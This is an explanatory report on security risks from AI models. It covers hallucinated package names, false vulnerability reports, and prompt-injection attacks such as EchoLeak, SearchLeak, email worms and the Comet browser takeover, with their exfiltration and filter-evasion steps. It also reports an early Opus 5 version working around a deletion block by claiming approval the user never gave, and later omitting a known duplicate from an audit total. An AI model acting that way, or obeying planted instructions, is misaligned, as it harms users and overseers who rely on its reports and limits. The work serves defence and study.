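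Larger models do much better, but they have barely improved on the best models of 2024. In April 2026, Churilov tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on Spracklen and colleagues' questions (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026).

| Models | Share of packages that did not exist |
|---|---|
| Commercial models, 2024 | 5.2% |
| Open models, 2024 | 21.7% |
| Churilov's five models, 2026 | 3.6% to 5.0% |
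| Eight models, some very small, 2026 (Python only) | 24.7% |
| The same eight models with retrieval | 11.5% |

The comparison over time is rough. Churilov took package names only from install commands and the lines of code that load packages, without asking the models to list any. The questions had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates look better. None of the five models is its maker's strongest today, and none had a search tool.

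All five models produced the same 104 nonexistent package names, so a single malicious package under one of them could reach users of four companies' products. Just over half of these names differ from a real package's name by one character. Churilov suggests that others come from informal package names in tutorials, since every company trains on much the same public text. An attacker could run a survey of this size for about $1,160.

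In November 2026 Churilov checked whether anyone had registered the invented names. About 1% (25 of 2,282) had become real packages within about six months. One carried malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or to defenders who reserved the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which attackers had published malware. The registries had removed the malware, and npm had put harmless placeholders under 13 of the names, but the models still recommended them.

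Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for six months. Names on the list were no more likely to be taken than similar names that had stayed private, which suggests that attackers are not yet searching such lists, but the experiment was large enough to detect only a large effect. Spracklen and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which a researcher published a package under an invented name, and people downloaded it and built other software on it. Each step of the attack has therefore happened at least once, but neither study documents a victim who installed malware because a model had made up its name.

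Checking that a package exists before installing it no longer protects users once an attacker has registered the invented name. A coding agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can look for the right one, but it gets no error if an attacker has published a package under that name. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes to stop invented names while the model is still writing, but this also depends on a list of packages that excludes the attacker's. It would be safer to check who published a package, how long ago, and how many people use it.

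Attackers can exploit invented web addresses in a similar way. If a model makes up a domain that nobody owns, such as a plausible address for a bank's login page, an attacker can buy the domain and put a fake login page there. If the model makes up a page on the bank's real domain, the link fails, because only the bank can publish there. The risk therefore depends on how often a model invents whole domains, which can't be inferred from the rates for packages. Domains also cost money, so an attacker has more reason to look for the ones that models invent repeatedly.

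### False reports to security teams

The program curl transfers data over the internet and runs in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has roughly thirty billion installations. A small team maintains it, and anyone can report a security flaw to them. Until January 2026, the project paid rewards for valid reports. Language models made it easy to write a long, plausible report of a flaw that didn't exist, and the maintainers had to study the code to refute each one.

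Stenberg tried several ways to stop these reports, according to LWN's coverage of a talk he gave in early 2026. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. In the end, curl stopped paying rewards altogether.

Within months, much of the load on curl came from reports that were true. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) writes that after March the number of reports doubled again and nearly all showed signs of AI help, but about 15% or 16% were real vulnerabilities. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) describes their quality as far higher than ever before. He was spending nearly all his working days on them.

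AI has clearly helped make curl safer. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) credits earlier AI tools with 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and with finding probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. By November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, but people and AI tools often worked together, so it is hard to say how many the tools found.

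Good tools still overstate what they find. In May, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. After several hours of work, the security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the last was an ordinary bug. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdicts:

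| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found something worth fixing in 41 of the 45 cases, so its main fault was calling bugs vulnerabilities. The team had also recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. Only one report was completely wrong. It had the problem backwards, and a maintainer who trusted its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about into software that runs almost everywhere.

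More often, the harm is lost time. At a confirmation rate of 15%, curl's maintainers assess six or seven reports for every vulnerability they find, and they can't tell in advance which ones matter. In July 2026 they stopped taking reports for a month to recover. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, called this possibly their best decision in a long while. He didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, but said he would be surprised if they had. In October the team brought a release forward to fix a high-severity flaw, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. A report like that is the kind a tired team most needs to catch. The project now asks people to file less serious reports in public so that others can help assess them.

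### Acting on an approval nobody gave

An agent that takes something false for granted may act before anyone sees the mistake, whereas a maintainer who receives a false report can still reject it. In the case from Opus 5's training mentioned earlier, the model worked around a policy block on deleting rows from a production table, meaning one that a live service depends on. It apparently claimed that the user had given an approval that appears nowhere in the conversation. In its written reasoning, the model had considered handing the operation back to the user, but it chose the workaround.

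An ordinary program checks a record of approval, such as an entry showing that a manager signed off on a payment. Here the only trace of approval was inside the model, where the user couldn't see or correct it. No attacker was involved, but for the table's owner the result could be the same as a breach of integrity. Anthropic doesn't say whether any data was lost.

This kind of imagined consent recurred in the transcripts. When Anthropic grouped its investigating model's findings, imagined consent for destructive actions was one of six main themes. In another, the model represented an action as destructive, or as going beyond the user's request, while taking it. A model that represents its action as exceeding its instructions needs training to stop, while one that assumes it has permission would have to learn to check the conversation for approval.

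This evidence comes from an early version of Opus 5 and has the same limits as the finding about invented facts. Anthropic's tests of the finished model were encouraging. In one, a colleague gave Opus 5 a faulty command for an unfamiliar tool and asked for something similar. Opus 5 nearly always read the documentation before running anything. In another, confusing evidence could lead a careless agent to take a healthy server out of service. Opus 5 reached the right conclusion every time, but the test included only cases where the right choice was to do nothing, so a merely hesitant model would also have scored well.

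False figures in finished work can cause losses too. In an expense audit, the same early version detected that it was about to count one receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and point out the overlap. The final report gave the inflated total without the explanation, so a company that relied on it would have used the wrong sum.

An attacker can also try to produce a false approval on purpose, as Ye and colleagues did when they added a claim that the user had written a planted command. A model that sometimes assumes consent on its own may be easy to mislead with such a claim.

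### Hidden text in an email

Attackers can also choose the false statement that a user will read. In August 2026 Ben Gibney, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, measured this with a simple email summariser in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. The summariser joined an email's headers and body into one string and sent it to Claude Haiku 4.5 with a short instruction to summarise. Gibney compared two emails that looked almost identical on screen. One also contained white, zero-size text that the reader couldn't see but the summariser passed to the model.

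The email contained 537 characters of visible text and a 472-character hidden instruction for the model to report a different amount and date without mentioning the instruction itself. Gibney ran each email ten times.

| What the summary contained | Ordinary email | Email with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| The real deadline, 21 August | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The planted date, 3 September | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
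| The planted amount, €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The planted amount was more than five times the real one. No summary mentioned the hidden text or showed a contradiction, because the model had left out the genuine details that would have revealed one.

The attack may not always work, even though it succeeded in all ten runs. Gibney set the model to choose the most likely token each time, so the ten runs were close to one run repeated. The test used only one message and one small model, and the summariser deliberately had no defences. A commercial product should be harder to fool. Still, the test shows how little an attacker needs if a developer joins everything into one string and adds no safeguards.

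Similar attacks on commercial assistants have added warnings to a summary instead of changing its facts. IT Brew (2025) described a demonstration in which hidden text made Google's Gemini add a false security alert with a fake support number. In March 2026 the security company Permiso reported that attackers could use text in an email to place deceptive alerts in Microsoft Copilot's summaries. In *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, Underhill (2026) quotes Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti, who was struck mainly by how much more convincing the message became inside the assistant's own interface. A reader who would distrust an alert in a stranger's email may believe it when it seems to come from Microsoft.

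### Links that bias later recommendations

Some assistants have a memory, a store of notes about the user that the software adds to later conversations. A false summary affects only one reading, but a note planted in memory can influence answers for weeks. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant such notes through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button is a link that opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page, as the user expects, but also to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves the note, it may favour that company when the user later asks for advice.

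Better separation of instructions from data would not stop this, because the link puts the company's request in the user's own message, and the software therefore gives it the user's authority. An assistant would have to recognise from the content that the user probably didn't mean to ask for the second part.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in fields such as finance, health and law, including one that sold security products. All were real businesses promoting themselves, and free tools for making the buttons had helped the practice spread. The count includes attempts that may have failed, because whether an assistant saved the note varied by product and over time. Microsoft says several behaviours people had reported in Copilot no longer work.

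A note that calls a website trustworthy could do damage if the site sells investments or medical advice. Microsoft also points out that many of these websites have comment sections. An assistant that treats the site as trustworthy might give more weight to strangers' comments there, so one company's advertising could give someone else a way to attack.

### Telling a planted error from a spontaneous one

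Suppose Dana's assistant reports that a supplier's invoice is for €46,200. If the figure is wrong, the model may have made it up, or someone may have planted it. The sentence sounds equally confident either way, because the model produces it by the same process.

Experience will also lead Dana to assume that a wrong summary is an ordinary mistake by the model. If an assistant makes a mistake in one summary out of 100, and attackers tamper with one in 10,000, then about 99% of the wrong summaries are the assistant's own mistakes. Dana would nearly always be right to blame the model and move on. An attacker's planted error is therefore harder to recognize when the assistant hallucinates more often.

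Opening the email would show Dana that the amount was wrong but not why. The visible text gives the correct figure, so the model would seem to have misread it. Asking for the summary again wouldn't show whether the error was planted, because Gibney's planted figures came back every time and so did many of the packages that models invented on their own. If the attack had biased a recommendation instead, Dana may have forgotten clicking the button weeks earlier, and there may be no single false sentence to check. Most assistants let users view stored memories, but Dana would first have to suspect that something was there.

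Finding the cause of a false output usually requires a record of everything the software put in the context window, including text the user never saw, and few users have that record. Even a developer who can read the model's internal activity might find nothing unusual, because a model that repeats a planted figure is copying it from the input and probably doesn't represent it as invented.

A second model that checks the summary can make the same mistake. If it receives the full email, hidden text included, it may find €46,200 there and approve the summary, or follow the hidden instruction. The check has to use the text Dana can see. Gibney recommends giving the summariser only that text too. An attacker would then have to write the lie where Dana could read it.

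## Attacks through email, calendars and office documents

Showing an assistant only the text that Dana can see would not stop every email attack. EchoLeak, the best-documented attack on an office assistant, needed no hidden text because its email was worded as instructions to the recipient. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. By sending one email to an employee, an outsider could obtain confidential data from the company's mail and files.

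An email from a stranger used to have no effect until a person read it. Copilot searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats for material relevant to a question, and copies what it finds into the context window. Anyone with an employee's address can add to that material by sending an email, even though only employees can ask Copilot questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, assumes an attacker who has no account and can only send email. The victim only has to ask Copilot now and then to summarise mail or look something up.

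Attackers can use other channels too. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) collects 36 attacks on products built on language models. Planted text reached Slack's assistant through a message in a public channel, Salesforce's through a web form for sales enquiries, and Notion's through an uploaded document. A company can't simply close a sales form or a mailbox to outsiders, because both exist to receive messages from them.

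### How the EchoLeak email got in

Microsoft used a classifier meant to keep planted instructions away from Copilot's model. It would probably have flagged an email that told Copilot to ignore its rules. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that researchers at Aim Labs got past the classifier with an email that addressed the recipient and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot.

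A classifier has little to distinguish such an email from ordinary mail, because the planted instructions looked much like the ones managers routinely send their staff about documents. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections, which developers need to train a classifier, are scarce. A filter can reduce the number of planted instructions that reach the model, but the designers of the rest of the product have to assume that some will.

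Copilot's search also had to retrieve the email, which could sit in the mailbox for weeks until the employee asked about a matching subject. Chang and colleagues got planted documents retrieved by tuning a string of tokens to each expected question, but Aim didn't know how Copilot's search represented text. Aim's researchers instead relied on the fact that search software usually splits a long document into passages and ranks each one separately. They wrote a long email with sections on employee onboarding, leave of absence, common HR questions and so on, and repeated the same instructions under every heading.

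Suppose each heading matches 2% of the questions employees ask, and no two headings match the same question. An email with one heading then has a 2% chance of coming up for any given question, and about a 10% chance of coming up at least once in five questions. With 20 headings, those chances rise to 40% and about 92%. Aim reported that its email came up for questions on various topics, but gave no rate.

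No safeguard at this stage separated outside email from internal documents. Reddy and Gujral argue that software should never put text from outside senders in the same prompt as internal files and the user's question. They say Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some contexts. Restricting these messages makes the assistant less useful, since employees often ask about them.

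### From an outside email to internal data

After Copilot retrieved the email, its context window contained the email, everything else it had fetched for the question, the earlier conversation, and details such as the user's name. The email included a planted instruction to provide the most sensitive item in the context window. The model, GPT-4 at the time, picked one out to include in its answer.

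Aim calls this an LLM scope violation, meaning that instructions from an untrusted source lead a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. On an ordinary computer, a guest's program can't open the payroll file, because the system checks the guest's permissions. Copilot worked with the permissions of the employee, who was allowed to see everything in its context window. Nothing checked whether a stranger's email should be able to control how Copilot used an internal file.

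The system violated the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. To follow this principle, the software has to track the source of each passage, even after copying it into the context window, and limit what an answer can do once outside text may have influenced it. Isolating outside text from private data would stop the attack at this point.

EchoLeak could leak anything in the model's context window, but the attacker couldn't freely choose what was there, because that depended largely on the employee's question. An employee who asked about holiday allowance would probably have exposed less than one who asked about a planned merger.

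### How the data left

Copilot couldn't send email by itself, but its answers could contain links. The planted instructions therefore had Copilot write a link to the attacker's server with the stolen item in its URL.

Copilot filtered out links to outside sites before showing an answer. But Markdown, the notation models use for formatting, allows several ways of writing a link, and the filter missed some of them. A safer filter would interpret an answer exactly as the display software does, then remove every outside address it finds.

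The user still had to click a link, so Aim had Copilot insert an image instead, which browsers request automatically. Microsoft had guarded against this with a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server wasn't on it. But the list included a Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. The browser sent its request to Teams, which passed the stolen data on to the attacker.

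Copilot also normally cites its sources, which could have led the employee to the email. But the attacker had written in the email that its recipient should never refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot didn't cite it. The employee would have seen what looked like a broken image. If the retrieval software had listed the sources itself, the model couldn't have omitted one.

Data has leaked through approved domains in other products too. The case closest to Dana's involved Superhuman, an email program with its own assistant. The security company PromptArmor found that when a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one planted email could make the assistant send out the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* traces this to a rule that allowed images from a Google domain. Google Forms runs on that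 domain and saves data sent to it in a web request. Superhuman fixed the problem quickly.

| Product | Approved domain | Why it let data out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Microsoft Teams | A Teams service fetched any address it received |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2026 | Bing | Bing's image search fetched any address it received |
| Superhuman | Google Docs | Google Forms saved whatever arrived in the request |
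| Salesforce Agentforce | An expired domain | Anyone could buy it, for $5 |

Before trusting a domain, a designer needs to know whether its owner is trustworthy and still owns it, and what every service on the domain does with an address or data from a stranger.

### Disclosure and repair

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft that month. Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished them on its own servers in May. It published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim released its research. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10.

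Customers had nothing to install. Ravia says they couldn't have protected themselves, since no administrator's setting would have blocked the attack. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), records no exploitation. Outsiders can't check this, and the attack was designed to go unnoticed. But the stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's Teams service, so the company was probably well placed to look for traces.

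Aim described EchoLeak as the first "zero-click" attack on a major AI application. The victim didn't have to click on anything from the attacker, but did have to ask Copilot a question. Willison saw it as an extended variant of earlier attacks. It was new mainly because it got past so many safeguards in one product, with no help from the victim beyond normal use.

### SearchLeak

A year later, the security company Varonis found a way to attack Copilot without planting an email. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to Microsoft's website with an instruction written into the address. As soon as an employee opened the link, Copilot's enterprise search ran the instruction as a prompt instead of treating it as search terms. Copilot ran it with the employee's access to mail, calendar and files.

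SearchLeak's attacker could choose the question instead of waiting for the user to ask a suitable one, as EchoLeak's attacker had to. The question could, for example, request a recent email with a login code in its subject line. The user had to click one link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that check links for fraud were unlikely to block it. Like the "Summarize with AI" buttons, the link put an outsider's words into the user's own message, where separating instructions from data doesn't help.

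The rest of the attack relied on ordinary web flaws. One was a race condition, a type of flaw programmers have known about for decades. Copilot neutralised dangerous formatting only when an answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so the browser had already requested the image by the time the safeguard ran. The request went to Bing, whose image search then fetched the attacker's address, which contained the stolen text.

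Bing was already on the list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak without closing this very similar route. Varonis notes that its attack needed all three flaws, so fixing any one would have stopped it, but attackers could still have combined the other two with new flaws. It advises developers to sanitize answers as they are displayed, and to treat any approved domain that fetches URLs for outsiders as a possible route for leaking data.

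In its 4 June advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft said it had fully fixed SearchLeak and recorded no exploitation. It rated the flaw critical but scored it only 6.5, apparently partly because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

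*Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes an earlier attack in which Varonis used the same opening against the consumer version of Copilot. The researchers were surprised that the opening still worked on the enterprise product, which was supposed to have stronger safeguards.

### Calendar invitations

Strangers can also send calendar invitations, and an assistant may well read them when the user asks about the day's appointments. In August 2025, researchers showed that text planted in an invitation could take over Google's Gemini assistant. EchoLeak only took information out of an account, but this attack, called *Invitation Is All You Need*, could operate smart-home devices and use the video-calling program Zoom to spy on the user.

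One defence is to have the assistant plan its actions from the user's request before it reads any outside text, and then follow that plan. If Dana asks for today's appointments, the plan contains a calendar search and nothing about the heating. An invitation could still falsify the list of appointments, but it couldn't add an action.

Brodt and colleagues explain how delayed instructions get around this. The attacker plants text in the invitation instructing the assistant to wait until the user next writes something ordinary, such as "thanks". That message starts a new round of planning while the planted text is still in the context window, and the assistant carries out the action as if the user had requested it. To prevent this, the software has to keep treating the invitation as outside text for the rest of the conversation, not only while answering the question that retrieved it.

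In GeminiJack, an attack published in December 2025, an attacker could make Gemini Enterprise, Google's business product, leak company data just by sharing a Google document or calendar invitation with someone. Brodt and colleagues classify it as a zero-click attack, like EchoLeak.

### Agents that act on mail

A hijacked agent can do more damage than a hijacked search assistant, because it can run programs as well as answer questions. Manus is a general-purpose agent that works on a virtual computer in the cloud. Adversa AI's *Manus Agent Security Risks* notes that Manus has full administrative control of that computer and unrestricted access to the internet. Users can connect it to Gmail, Google Drive, GitHub and the payment service Stripe. They can also set it to start a task when an email arrives, so an attacker may not have to wait for the user to ask a question.

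In October 2026, *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Salt Labs researchers had found a way around Manus's guardrails. Earlier research suggests what an attacker might do after getting in. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* showed that a planted instruction could get Manus to open part of its computer to the public internet without asking anyone. The computer also ran a browser-based code editor, and its password was stored in a local file.

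Requiring a person's approval for that step would have been an obvious improvement, but approval can fail too. *Nothing to See Here* (Padilla Soqui, 2026) describes an email disguised as a routine request for a company backup. The email hijacked an agent connected to Antigravity, a Google platform, and made it search for the private keys that give access to other computers. The agent hid its commands and persuaded the user to approve the theft.

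The user in that case relied on an explanation that the attacker had influenced. An approval screen is much more useful if ordinary software fills it in with the exact command, the files involved and where the data will go.

Attackers can also send stolen data out through the assistant's own service. In September 2026 the security company Check Point demonstrated an attack in which one planted instruction made ChatGPT read a victim's connected Gmail account while it answered the victim's questions normally. ChatGPT passed what it found to the attacker's ChatGPT account, according to Security Arsenal's *ChatGPT Prompt Injection Flaw Exfiltrated Gmail Data to Attacker Account* (2026). A company that blocks traffic to unfamiliar servers might not notice, because employees use ChatGPT all the time.

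People who run an agent on their own computers face similar attacks. Bansal summarises two studies of one such agent, OpenClaw, in *Prompt Injection via vCards and Email Enables RCE and Data Exfiltration*. Varonis showed that a single email could instruct an agent to forward login credentials and customer data to an outside address, though the credentials were fakes made for the test. Imperva found that OpenClaw passed shared contacts and location pins to the model without marking them as untrusted, which let an attacker run code. OpenClaw's developers have fixed the flaw Imperva found.

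### The promptware kill chain

Security specialists often describe a break-in as a kill chain, a series of steps the attacker must complete. The idea is useful because a defender who can't prevent one step may still block another. Brodt and colleagues apply it to planted instructions, which they call promptware when the instructions make a model behave like malicious software. Their chain has seven stages, and the last column shows how many of their 36 cases, dated from February 2023 to January 2026, included each one.

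| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the context window | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or instructions forbid | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The planted text has the model find out which files and tools it can use | 1 |
| Persistence | The planted text survives to affect later conversations | 17 |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
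| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other programs, agents or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, sends messages or causes other harm | 36 |

In these attacks, reconnaissance comes after entry, rather than before it as in a conventional break-in, because someone who plants text on a web page may not know which product will read it. Most attackers in the list could skip reconnaissance because they had already chosen a product and written their instructions for it. Command and control needs an assistant that can fetch text from the internet, and usually needs persistence first.

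EchoLeak counts as a four-stage attack, although two of the stages fit their categories only loosely. Under privilege escalation, the paper lists Copilot's automatic mixing of outside and internal text, which involved no jailbreak in the usual sense. The persistence stage was an email that sat in the mailbox until a search found it. The number of stages is a better guide to how an attack works than to how much harm it does, since a two-stage attack on a mailbox full of sensitive email could be worse than a five-stage attack on an empty account.

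The attacks have become more elaborate. None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of 12 (58%) in 2024 and 15 of 21 (71%) since then. No case had more than five. The change after 2023 is clear, but the later rise could easily be chance in such a small sample. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers, so the trend reflects what researchers have managed to build, which may be well ahead of what criminals do.

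### Staying in memory and spreading by mail

The planted text persisted in two main ways. In nine of the 17 cases, it stayed in an email, document or similar source and took effect only when a search retrieved it, so deleting the source removes the threat. In six others, it reached the assistant's memory or another store that the software loads every time, where it remains even after the original email is deleted.

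Memory can give an attacker lasting control. In a demonstration from October 2024, planted text led ChatGPT to save a note with instructions to check a GitHub page repeatedly for further orders. The attacker could then change the orders by editing the page, without contacting the victim again. Reprompt, the attack on consumer Copilot, also fetched new instructions from the attacker's server, but only during one session.

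Planted text can also copy itself from one mailbox to another. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a worm of the kind that Greshake and colleagues had warned about, on email assistants that use retrieval. When the assistant retrieves an infected email from the mailbox while writing a reply, the model copies the planted text into the reply, possibly with private data.

How widely a worm spreads depends on how many new mailboxes each infected mailbox infects. Suppose an infected assistant sends copies to 20 people who use the same kind of assistant. If each copy has a 10% chance of taking effect, each infected mailbox infects two more on average, and the tenth round adds about 1,000. If the chance is 2%, each infects only 0.4 on average, and the outbreak usually ends after one or two mailboxes. A defence that only makes injections less likely to work could therefore stop a worm,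 even though it can't guarantee any one user's safety.

ZombieAgent, an attack published in January 2026, could persist in an assistant's memory and copy itself. The security company Radware demonstrated it on ChatGPT, using the connectors that link the assistant to Gmail, GitHub and other services. BeyondMachines describes it as a persistent spying tool that could take data from connected accounts without the user's knowledge.

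All of these attacks on memory and mailboxes were demonstrations. No criminal is known to have released an email worm of this kind or controlled someone's assistant through its memory. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that ordinary companies have tried are a mild form of persistence. The first real financial loss the paper reports came in November 2024, when an attacker took $47,000 from an AI-controlled cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker posed as an administrator in messages sent directly to the agent, and used neither email nor memory.

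### Phishing emails written for assistants

Criminals have started to put instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails, though so far mostly as an addition to older tricks. On 7 October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described a campaign in which each message had two targets. The person received a password-protected attachment that led to malware or a theft of login details (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Email scanners can't easily open this kind of file, but the person can, because the message contains the password.

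The hidden text was there in case the user ignored the message. It could lead an assistant to describe the email as genuine or urgent in an inbox summary, and so bring the user back to the attachment. This aim is much simpler than EchoLeak's. The assistant doesn't have to send any data or use any tools, so the attack works even on one that can only summarise.

The sample also looked like internal mail. It came from a public-sector domain, carried a trusted spam score, and listed the same address as sender and recipient. A filter based on sender reputation would probably have let it through.

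Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden instructions for the summarising assistant to add a false priority task, which was to change a supplier's payment details. If an employee followed the summary, the next payment would go to the attacker. Gibney's laboratory test suggests that an assistant without defences could follow such instructions.

Mascellino's article gives no number of messages or victims, and describes no known case of an assistant acting on the hidden text. It is good evidence that criminals are trying this tactic, but not that they are succeeding. Criminals might add hidden text even if it rarely works, because it takes almost no extra effort when they are already sending the email. Five days later, Arntz (2026) warned of the same tactic in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, published on the website of another security company, Malwarebytes.

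Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported a similar tactic in July 2025, with malicious prompts placed inside harmless-looking emails. A month later, Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, described a phishing campaign that sent users an ordinary warning that their password was about to expire. The emails also contained hidden text, apparently meant for the automated tools that security teams use to analyse suspicious mail.

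An email can contain hidden text without containing instructions for an assistant. In July 2026 Barracuda counted more than a million phishing emails padded with harmless text that recipients couldn't see, according to Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026). The text was meant to make the emails look innocent to filters, including those that use AI. Counting it as prompt injection would greatly overstate how often criminals attack assistants.

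Barracuda recommends removing hidden text before an email reaches an assistant, which would help against these campaigns but not against an email like EchoLeak's. It also advises companies to have a person approve payments and changes to a supplier's details. That can protect the money even if the assistant has been deceived, provided the person checks with the supplier instead of relying only on the assistant's summary.

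## Attacks through AI browsers and browser extensions

An AI browser can open any page on the web and act on every site where the user is logged in, including webmail and online banking, whereas an office assistant can reach only the accounts its software connects to. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are browsers with a built-in agent, while Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension that adds an agent to an ordinary browser. Both kinds can carry a user's private data from one site to another, which browsers have long prevented websites from doing on their own.

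### The same-origin policy

Suppose Dana logs in to a bank in one tab and opens a stranger's website in another. The browser stores a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies Dana as logged in, and sends it with each request to the bank. Websites can also run scripts, which are programs that load with the page. If browsers let any script read any page, the stranger's script could fetch Dana's bank statement.

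The same-origin policy prevents this. A page's origin consists of three parts of its address:

origin = (scheme, host name, port number).

The scheme is usually http or https, the host name identifies the site, and the port number identifies a service on its server. A script can read another page's data only if both pages have the same scheme, host name and port number. Two product pages in the same online shop normally do, but the bank's page and the stranger's page don't.

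The policy restricts only scripts, so Dana can still copy a balance from the bank's page and paste it into another site. Similarly, an agent reads one page, keeps the contents in its context window and types into another. No script reads anything across the boundary, so the policy does not apply.

### How an agent browses

An agent works in cycles. At the start of each one, the software gives the model a web page as HTML, simplified text, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is the outline of buttons, fields and labels that browsers build for screen readers. The model plans its next step and writes a tool call, such as one to click a button or fill in a field, and the resulting page starts the next cycle. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that a complex task can take dozens or even hundreds of tool calls. The result of any call can bring a stranger's text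 into the context window.

Pages the agent read earlier usually stay in its context window too. If the agent has just paid a bill for Dana, the account number may still be there when it opens a discussion forum, where an attacker can plant an instruction to reveal the number.

### The attack on Comet

Brave, which makes a competing browser, gave the first clear demonstration of such an attack in August 2025. Two of its security staff, Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, described how a single comment on the discussion site Reddit could take over a Comet user's Perplexity account. The comment's instructions sat behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. When the user pressed Comet's button to summarise the page, Comet passed part of the page to the model without separating it from the user's request. The agent then took four steps:

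1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address.
2. It started a new login with that address, so Perplexity emailed a one-time code.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
4. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

The attacker needed only those two items to log in. The data had moved across three origins, from Perplexity and Gmail to Reddit, although the user had asked only for a summary. The attacker had to be able to post a comment on Reddit, but didn't need to control the site.

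Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and two days later Perplexity put in a first fix, which Brave found incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that a further fix had worked, but after publishing its account on 20 August, Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave has a commercial interest in finding faults in Comet, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw. The demonstration did not include a success rate.

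*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such leaks happen. In each run, the user first had the agent do a task involving private information on one site, such as a bank or a pharmacy. The user then asked for something harmless on a second site, where the attacker had planted instructions to disclose that information. The researchers used mostly simulated pages and paired ten kinds of private site with five kinds of public site. They counted a leak only if the exact data the attacker wanted appeared on the second site.

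They tested Comet with three different models and Atlas with GPT-5.5, running each of the 50 pairings three times by hand. Overall, Comet leaked the data in roughly 61% to 67% of runs, depending on the model, and Atlas in 66%. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs when the second site was a Google Form, but in only 12 of 30 when it was a GitHub page. This may be because the attacker controlled the entire form, and a form that asks for personal details looks normal. Three runs per pairing are too few to compare individual sites, but the overall rates show that Comet was still vulnerable after the repairs.

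An agent can also leak data without an attack. Some web pages contain a frame that displays a page from another site. The researchers asked BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, to summarise everything on such a page and write the summary into a text box there. BrowserOS copied private data out of the frame every time. It never leaked data when it visited two separate pages with no planted text.

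They then modified BrowserOS to label each piece of data with its origin, pass the label on to anything the model wrote from that data, and ask the user before writing it to a different origin. This stopped every unauthorised leak in their tests and made the browser 2% to 6% slower. However, many useful tasks move data between sites, so users might be asked often.

### A puzzle that ends in stolen credentials

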